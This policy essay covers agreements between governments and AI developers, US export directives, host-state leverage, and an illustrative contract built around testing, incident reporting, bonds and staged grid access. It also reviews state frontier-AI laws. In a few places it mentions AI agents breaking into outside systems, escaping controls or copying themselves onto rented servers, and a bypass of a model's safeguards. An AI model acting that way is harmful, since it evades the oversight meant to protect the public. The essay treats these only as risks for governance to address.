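| MOU | Safety terms | Other benefits to the host | Legal force | Length and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible programme for sharing technical information | Possible help with public services and infrastructure | "Not legally binding" | No stated length or exit clause |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with safety institutions | Economic data, training, support for start-ups | "Not intended to have legal effect" | No stated length or exit clause |
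| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response | Research, policy advice, training | Not announced | Not announced |
| Rwanda and Anthropic, 2026 | None announced | Software licences, usage credits, training, help with health programmes | Not announced | Three years |

Britain's technology department, DSIT, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), in which most of the concrete items follow the words "may include". One of these items was exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. Two months later, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a British data-centre project, which it paused in April 2026. The pause did not breach the memorandum, because OpenAI had promised only to explore taking part in the zones.

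The MOU published by the Australian Government (2026) is firmer on data centres, where Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations. The government writes those expectations, so it has a standard for judging the company. However, the MOU gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulation. This protects Australia from favouritism, but it also leaves the government with no benefit under the MOU to withdraw if Anthropic falls short.

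Non-binding agreements are at least quick to make. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) observes that non-binding agreements between states attract more participants because they have no built-in penalty for non-compliance. An MOU with a company has the same appeal, and it can give officials a contact to call in an emergency.

### When the home government objects

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which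 other public models could also find.

The order had an uncertain legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Digital Policy Alert records that the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and ended the whole directive on 30 June. Host states therefore still do not know whether American law allows such an order.

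Anthropic is trying to bring its most advanced models "on soil" in Singapore, but local servers would not have protected Singaporean users from the June directive, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

In September the White House instead asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, Politico reported on the 24th. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first and described this as the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

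Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September without giving the institute access. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But his testers had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

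The United States has a reasonable security argument. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional copy or user increases the risk of a leak before anyone has repaired the flaws. But Britain uses much of the same software and needs time to repair it too. A rule that gave American agencies a fixed head start of a week or two would address most of the American concern without making British testers wait indefinitely.

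The White House then reversed its decision. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, when Bloomberg asked him how long the reversal would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

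Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, and a country with weaker ties to the United States might have waited longer. The request came even though the British and American governments had promised to advance the partnership between their testing institutes in a 2025 memorandum published by the White House.

A binding contract between Britain and Anthropic might have helped in September, but probably not in June. The June directive was a legal order, and contracts commonly excuse a party from doing what the law forbids. A request does not excuse a breach, so a developer that chose to follow one could owe compensation. It might still prefer to pay, because its home government can hurt it far more than a host state can.

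Requests can also be hard to refuse. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its next model, and that OpenAI agreed, although Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the White House says its role in choosing which organisations get early access is voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disputed this.

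### What host states have to bargain with

A host state's best source of leverage is usually its market. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Italy did not need an agreement with OpenAI, because it already had a privacy law and an authority willing to enforce it.

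Few countries matter as much commercially. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that India accounts for 16 percent of ChatGPT's visitors and Brazil for 5.8 percent, the largest shares after that of the United States. Many of those visitors probably pay nothing, so the two countries' shares of revenue may be smaller. Singapore uses Claude nearly six times as much as its population would predict, but it has only about six million people, so its total usage is similar to that of an average country of about 35 million.

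Public contracts give a small state even less power. More than 1,500 engineers and technical staff at Singapore's government technology agency have adopted Anthropic's coding tool. If the agency paid $200 a month for each of 1,500 users, it would spend $3.6 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the $81 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in November. Anthropic might worry more about losing the agency's endorsement than its money, since banks and other governments in the region may follow Singapore's example.

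A data-centre site is worth more, but the host country has the least control before construction. Stargate UK was to start with 8,000 advanced chips and could have grown to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). When OpenAI paused it, Britain had no running site to disconnect and no binding promise to enforce. Even a country with a completed data centre needs US permission to import many of the best chips.

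Singapore also has a financial link to Anthropic. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in the company in 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. A large investor can ask questions that a customer cannot. But GIC invests to earn a return, so a sanction that hurt Anthropic would also hurt Singapore's savings. If the investment came with a board seat, CFIUS could review it, and the home government would again have the final say.

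Data and local knowledge may be easier to exchange for cooperation. Singaporean institutions have helped Anthropic test its models in Mandarin, Malay and Tamil as well as English. Indian researchers had to build new tests for caste bias because the standard American tests did not cover it. A developer that wants to sell in these countries needs this kind of work. A state should hand over valuable data in stages, as with a grid connection.

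Skilled testers can also be useful to a developer, though that may change if they threaten to delay a release. Anthropic, for example, cited the British institute's work on Fable's safeguards when it defended the model in June.

### Would demanding terms drive developers away?

Developers and other technology companies have sometimes delayed or withheld products in response to government demands. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot, Bard, after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had received too little information. Google launched Bard there a month later with extra privacy controls. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

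Google and Meta responded differently to a 2023 Canadian law that required large platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada and was still blocking it two years later. News probably mattered more to Google's search engine than to Meta's social networks. A host state can therefore expect a developer to comply when the developer would lose more by withdrawing its service than by accepting the terms.

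The Stargate UK case is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI cited regulation and energy costs in the statement quoted by Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). But the regulatory dispute was about copyright, Britain had no law requiring safety tests of frontier models, and OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before a share listing. Cheaper electricity might have done more to save the project than looser safety rules.

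If a small country required thirty days of testing before a model went on sale, the developer would probably sell it elsewhere first. The country would usually get each model a month late, which many users could tolerate. The delay would be more serious for cyber defence. British officials have used frontier models to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and attackers elsewhere would not have to wait for the country's tests. A sensible rule would let the country's own security staff use the model during the test period.

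The problem is also worse for poorer countries than the public record shows. Companies make the news when they leave Canada or Italy, but they don't have to explain why they never set up a local service in a small country. The EU's success in getting changes from Google is therefore weak evidence of what Rwanda could demand.

### Bargaining as a group

Suppose early testing would cost a developer $500 million in delayed sales and extra work, and the developer earns $200 million a year in each of ten countries. If only one country demanded the tests, the developer would rather leave than accept them. If all ten demanded the same tests and agreed to share the results, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year, so it would do better to accept. The countries would also need only one team of testers between them.

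The countries would all have to keep the condition. Each could attract investment by quietly dropping it while the other nine kept it, and a developer would have good reason to offer one of them a discount to drop it. A group is more stable if its members would lose a benefit by leaving, such as access to the shared test results.

Governments have bargained together over vaccines since the late 1970s. About 40 countries and territories buy through the Revolving Fund of the Pan American Health Organization. The fund combines their orders, charges every member the same price for a given vaccine, and has generally required manufacturers to offer it their lowest price. A small Caribbean island with no vaccine industry can therefore buy on the same terms as a much larger country, which it could not do alone.

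A supplier's home state can keep a group of buyers from getting supplies on time, as India did during the COVID-19 pandemic. COVAX, a scheme that bought vaccines mainly for poorer countries, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when infections surged there. Partly as a result, COVAX did not deliver its first billion doses until January 2022, though it had planned to deliver two billion in 2021.

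The EU also bought as a group, and had a stronger position when AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than planned. Its contract was under Belgian law, and in June 2021 a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. The EU also had factories on its territory and could block exports, as Italy did in March 2021 when it stopped a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

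A group of host states negotiating with AI developers would resemble COVAX more than the EU, because the main American developers are subject to American export controls. The group would be less vulnerable to those controls if it included countries that supply something the United States needs, such as the Netherlands, which makes essential machines for chip factories. It could then bargain with the American government as well as the companies, though the United States might retaliate.

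Existing cooperation is much more modest. In May 2026 Australia and Britain agreed to share information about AI risks and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The agreement should help Australia's new institute learn faster, but its published aims do not include joint demands on developers.

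### Would poorer countries become dependent again?

Rwanda's MOU with Anthropic looks much like an aid agreement. Anthropic's announcement lists support for plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria, as well as training, usage credits and 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, uses the phrase "strong country ownership", which is familiar from aid. Neither announcement mentions safety tests, incident reports or a penalty for either side.

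The licences are a small gift. At $20 a month, the usual American price, 2,000 of them would cost $480,000 a year, which Rwanda could cover itself if it had to. The dependence would come later, if hospitals and ministries built their daily work around Claude and the credits then ran out. Aid recipients have often faced this problem when donors paid to build clinics but left the government to fund staff and repairs.

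Rich countries can become dependent in the same way. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators who rely on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it. But Britain can pay for a second supplier and has its own experts to judge both.

Poorer countries often lack the means to check what they receive. Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and many described a shortage of computing power as a major obstacle. Only 33 countries host data centres capable of training or running advanced AI, and access to a closed model for testing can cost thousands of dollars. Dias also lists fear of diplomatic backlash as an obstacle. Aid recipients who could not risk offending a donor were in a similar position.

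Unlike an aid recipient, a country that relies on foreign AI can keep using what it was given after support is withdrawn, if it has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes. An open-weight backup would have kept a health service running during the 18 days of the American directive in June, though probably with a weaker model. The country would still need computers and people to run the model, and would have to check its safety itself.

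Rwanda could also score Anthropic on its training, licences and credits, as it scored its donors. This would probably help local delivery more than long-term funding. For safety, Dias recommends starting with cheaper checks of how a company is organised. A ministry could ask who at Anthropic receives reports of harm in Rwanda and how quickly they reply, without needing the computing power to test the model.

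## What would a workable agreement contain?

A workable agreement would contain a few duties that outsiders can check, benefits that arrive in stages, and a neutral panel that decides whether either side has broken its word. A side that broke its word would lose money. The draft below is an illustration, and its sums and deadlines are assumptions. No government appears to have signed anything like it.

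### An illustrative agreement

A government offers a developer a 1-gigawatt grid connection in four stages over four years. In return, the developer gives government testers access to its models before deployment and reports serious incidents within 72 hours. It also accepts a jointly chosen external auditor and posts a $2 billion bond with an escrow agent. A standing panel of three decides disputes. Each side names one member, and those two choose the chair, much as in investment arbitration.

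| Part | Test access | Incident notice | Auditor | Bond | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First internal use, with tools or a network connection, of a model above an agreed size | Any employee learns that an agent has entered an outside system or escaped its controls | Signature, then every year | Signature | The date set for each tranche |
| Duty | Hand over the model, with and without product safeguards, and wait 30 days before release | Send a short notice within 72 hours | Open sites, logs and staff to the auditor | Deposit $2bn | Supply 150, 200, 250 and then 400 megawatts |
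| Verification | Testers compare their model with the one on sale | Auditor reads the alert logs each quarter | Auditor reports to both sides | Escrow agent's statements | Meter readings |
| Sanction | Loss of the bond and a year's delay to all later tranches | $5m a day if late, up to $50m; $400m for concealment or for having no monitoring | $10m a day for refusing entry; after 30 days, the same as for an untested release | No power until the developer pays | About $15,000 per megawatt per day late; after 90 days, return of a quarter of the bond |
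| Counter-duty | Government finishes on time and protects trade secrets | Government staffs the channel day and night and publishes a summary within 90 days | Government pays half the fee | Government draws on it only after a ruling | Developer pays for equipment and electricity |
| Exit | Six months' notice; models already in training stay covered | Duty continues for a year after notice | Ends with a final audit | Agent returns it after the final audit | Six months' notice; government completes or pays for any tranche under way |

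Testers get access when internal use begins because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. They get the model without its product safeguards because OpenAI's measurements showed that the safeguards can mask dangerous behaviour. The 72 hours start as soon as any employee knows, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its leaders understood them. The government has to staff the channel because Australian officials left OpenAI's notice unread for almost 36 hours. Both sides choose and pay the auditor because factories in Gujarat got more honest audits once they no longer hired the auditors.

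An escrow agent holds the bond because lenders often failed to impose penalties when they had to do it themselves. The panel rules on breaches because, under the Cotonou Agreement, the complaining party judged its own case. Sanctions vary in size because a government will seldom impose one that badly hurts its own side. The agreement sets a date as well as a price for the government's duty because Norway's promise to Indonesia set only a price. The agreement contains only five promises, compared with about 45 conditions in an average World Bank adjustment loan.

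The last tranche is the largest so that much of the power can still be withheld late in the agreement. The IMF had nothing left to withhold from Ghana after its final payment. The table below shows how the threat shrinks as power is delivered. It uses the earlier estimate that a year's delay costs about $5.5 million per megawatt, and assumes a 90 percent chance that a breach is detected and a 90 percent chance that a detected breach is sanctioned.

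| Tranches delivered | Power still to come | Loss for releasing an untested model | Largest gain this would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW | $7.5bn | $6.1bn |
| One | 850 MW | $6.7bn | $5.4bn |
| Two | 650 MW | $5.6bn | $4.5bn |
| Three | 400 MW | $4.2bn | $3.4bn |
| Four | None | $2.0bn | $1.6bn |

In the earlier example, a thirty-day wait cost a developer $1 billion in sales if its rivals had to wait too, and the agreement was always enough to make it wait. If a rival was free to release its own model, waiting cost the developer $5 billion, and the agreement was no longer enough once the government had delivered two tranches.

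### Three disputes

A late incident report is the simplest case. Suppose an engineer finds on 1 March that an agent has entered a hospital's computer system, but the developer's notice arrives on 12 March, eight days after the deadline. The auditor has five days to establish the date of discovery from the logs. If the developer disputes that date, the panel has 28 days to rule. British construction law normally gives adjudicators 28 days too, and the loser has to comply even if it goes on to sue. The escrow agent then pays the government $40 million from the bond. The developer has to top up the bond within 30 days, and the grid connection stays on schedule.

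The charge for lateness is capped at $50 million so that a developer that has missed the deadline still has a reason to report. In the earlier example, publicity cost the developer $180 million in sales, and an outsider had a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden incident. Reporting very late would cost $230 million, which is the lost sales plus the capped charge. Staying silent would cost an average of $232 million, which is 40 percent of the combined $580 million in lost sales and penalty. Without the cap, a developer more than ten days late would do better to stay silent.

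If the developer turns the auditor away from a laboratory to protect trade secrets, the dispute needs a faster decision, so the panel's chair decides alone, within 48 hours, whether the auditor may enter and on what terms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 state law, offers suitable terms. Under this law, a developer may restrict copying and note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, but it must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit.

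A developer that still refuses to let the auditor in loses $300 million of its bond over 30 days. It then faces the same penalty as for releasing an untested model: it loses the rest of the bond and waits another year for any powers it has not yet received. The penalty has to rise that far because a developer hiding a breach that would cost it $4 billion would pay $300 million to keep the auditor out.

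In the last case the government is at fault. The 250-megawatt tranche is due on 1 June, but the energy minister holds it back because the developer's chief executive has criticised the government. The government may withhold power only after a ruling against the developer, and there is none. The panel has 28 days to confirm what the government owes, and the debt grows from 1 June at about $3.8 million a day. If the minister releases the power after 120 days, the government pays about $450 million from a fund that the legislature approved with the agreement. The developer also gets back $500 million of its bond. It still has to report incidents and admit testers, because suspending those duties would mostly hurt the public.

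The agreement makes political interference expensive but does not prevent it. The panel cannot make the minister connect the site, and the minister does not personally pay the $450 million. The government could also retaliate outside the agreement, as Anthropic says the Pentagon did. A clause could treat retaliation as a breach, but motives are hard to prove, and two American courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives.

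### When a trigger goes out of date

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An agreement with the same fixed threshold could soon cover more models than testers could examine. It would also miss a model below the threshold that had a dangerous new ability.

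California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to these definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Both are sensible tests for any trigger. But the recommended changes take effect only if the legislature passes them.

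The illustrative agreement puts its triggers in an annex. The developer, the government or the auditor can propose changes to the annex, but only the panel, with help from technical advisers, can adopt them. The developer should not control the terms alone, since it could withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge. A developer would not want the government to control them either, given the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses".

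The panel has 14 days to decide. A new trigger lasts six months, and the panel can renew it if the evidence still supports it. It can change which models and events the duties cover, but it can't add duties, enlarge the bond or delay a tranche. A developer that objects can leave on six months' notice, but it gives up any power the government has not started to build.

A model trained with a fifth of the threshold compute might be able to copy itself onto rented servers. If the auditor reports this on 1 April, the panel could extend test access by 15 April to every model with that ability, whatever its size. If the model is already on sale, testers have to examine it while customers use it, so the new trigger comes too late to prevent early harm.

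### Would a statute do better?

A statute can bind developers that would never sign an agreement, and three American states already have one for frontier models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
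| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m | Revenue above $500m |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Main duties on the state | Review reports, publish annual totals, recommend new definitions | Run an oversight office, review reports, recommend changes from 2028 | Review reports, keep them secure, recommend changes from 2029 |

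Illinois generally adopted the stronger version where California's and New York's laws differed (DLA Piper, 2026). It copied California's whistleblower protection, which New York lacks, and New York's higher penalties. Crowell & Moring reads each law as covering any developer whose models people in that state can use, so few major developers could avoid all three.

The laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days run from the developer's discovery of an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, starts its 72 hours no later than when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses similar wording. That wording makes it harder for a company to wait until its managers have formally concluded that there was an incident. But all three laws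 define an incident in nearly the same narrow way, so they would miss many break-ins that the illustrative agreement covers.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that only Illinois requires an independent audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to test a model. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

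The penalties are very small for these companies. At the annual rate that Anthropic reported in November, it earns $3 million in about 20 minutes. But a statute can impose much larger penalties, as the EU's AI Act does. New York's law is also easier to extend than the other two. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the new oversight office can write rules, including extra reporting requirements.

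None of the three laws requires developers to give government testers a model. They place duties on public agencies, but the California and Illinois laws set no penalty for an agency that neglects those duties. The Illinois law does fund its agency by charging large developers the cost of administering it.

### What Congress might change

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when Keith reported on the dispute over state laws in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

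The version they introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan instead proposed a floor, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would probably let Illinois keep its audits. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which may not be obvious if one requires more frequent audits and the other requires auditors to be more independent. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal for the government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

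Technology companies have a reasonable argument for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warns that states could define AI products differently and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small businesses. This problem is still limited for frontier models, because the three existing laws use nearly the same definitions.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but it is unclear what form AI legislation will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, though divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

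Meanwhile, the administration is using funding conditions against the states. Executive Order 14365 makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### Pledges, mandates and rewards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a good case for flexible voluntary commitments. Companies can change their controls as their models change and choose an expert auditor that does not need a government licence. Auditors may find a flaw before it does harm. If something still goes wrong, their records can help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato adds that the FTC could punish a company that breaks the White House Accord, because the accord is public.

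Cato also criticises the Accord for leaving the government's role undefined. It asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government would punish a breach with a fine or with something like the export controls it used on Anthropic's models. The illustrative agreement settles the second question by specifying a penalty for each breach, and another clause could settle the first. Cato seems too confident in the FTC, given the Accord's vague wording.

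Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House commitments, wants the federal government to go further. He told Sanger (2026) that he and his colleagues knew at the time that pledges would not be enough, and that the rapid progress of AI has made government action more necessary. Sanger adds that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. A mandate also applies to developers that refuse to sign a pledge. But President Biden followed the pledges with an executive order, which the next president revoked, so Buchanan's argument is strongest as a case for a statute.

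David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, defends the Accord as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement". He is probably right that a treaty would take years, but governments can act without one, as three states have shown.

In *Catalytic Regulation*, law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding developers for verified safety through tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and public awards. Such rewards face less political resistance than mandates and can change how a rich company divides its resources. By his account, OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

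Arbel also cites an American scheme that publicly recognises safe workplaces, whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence for the scheme, because safe workplaces are more likely to join. He acknowledges that tax credits have a further problem because many safety tests largely measure a model's general ability. A company could therefore earn a safety credit for ordinary product development. The tranches in the illustrative agreement are also rewards, but they depend on acts such as admitting testers, which are easier to verify than safety itself.

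### Would the terms entrench the largest companies?

AI Central, a commentary blog, argues that the White House Accord lets six large companies write the rules for everyone else. All six already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress turned the Accord into law, smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to set all of this up. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors. Cato makes a milder complaint, that smaller companies had no say in an agreement that may later govern them.

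Incumbents have an interest in rules they already meet, but the effect on rivals depends on who has to follow the rules. The state laws exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the heaviest duties, which protects most start-ups but not companies just above that line. Illinois charges each large developer a "pro rata share" of the law's running costs but does not specify how to calculate it. If the agency divided the bill equally, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as Google.

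The illustrative agreement is more vulnerable to this charge than the state laws. Few companies could lock up $2 billion, and grid capacity that goes to one developer is not available to another. One remedy is to set the bond at 2.5 percent of annual revenue. At its November revenue rate, Anthropic would still post about $2 billion, but a company earning $1 billion a year would post $25 million. The government could also publish the terms, offer them to any qualified developer and reserve some capacity for smaller ones. A public body should write the testing standards, because the signatories would prefer tests that suit their systems.

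### A contract as a supplement to law

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with publication, then adding contracts and finally law. A company can publish who has the power to stop a model without anyone else's consent, a contract can give that power to an outsider, and a law can make the arrangement last. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. States departed from this order for frontier AI by passing laws before any developer had signed a contract like the one above.

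A contract would work better if a law supported it. If a statute made every developer wait thirty days for tests, waiting would cost a signatory about $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the bond alone could deter a breach worth that much. The statute's duties would also continue after the last tranche. The contract would add a much larger sanction than the state laws provide, and compensation if the government failed to meet its obligations. A legislature willing to impose large fines would need the contract less, though a developer would still want it as protection against the government.

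A contract can also weaken the law. As introduced, another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would need either to publish safety documents or to have a suitable agreement with a federal agency. California's SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Federal officials could therefore remove some of a developer's duties under California law without a vote in Congress or in California.

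SB 315 has a better rule. Its duties add to those under other laws and do not replace them, and the illustrative agreement should contain the same clause. The legislature should also approve the agreement's main terms in public when it sets aside the money for late payments.

Both sides would need to practise. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a system as unproven until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers. Once a year, the auditor could have the developer halt a running model, and could send the government a mock incident report at night to see how long officials take to read it.
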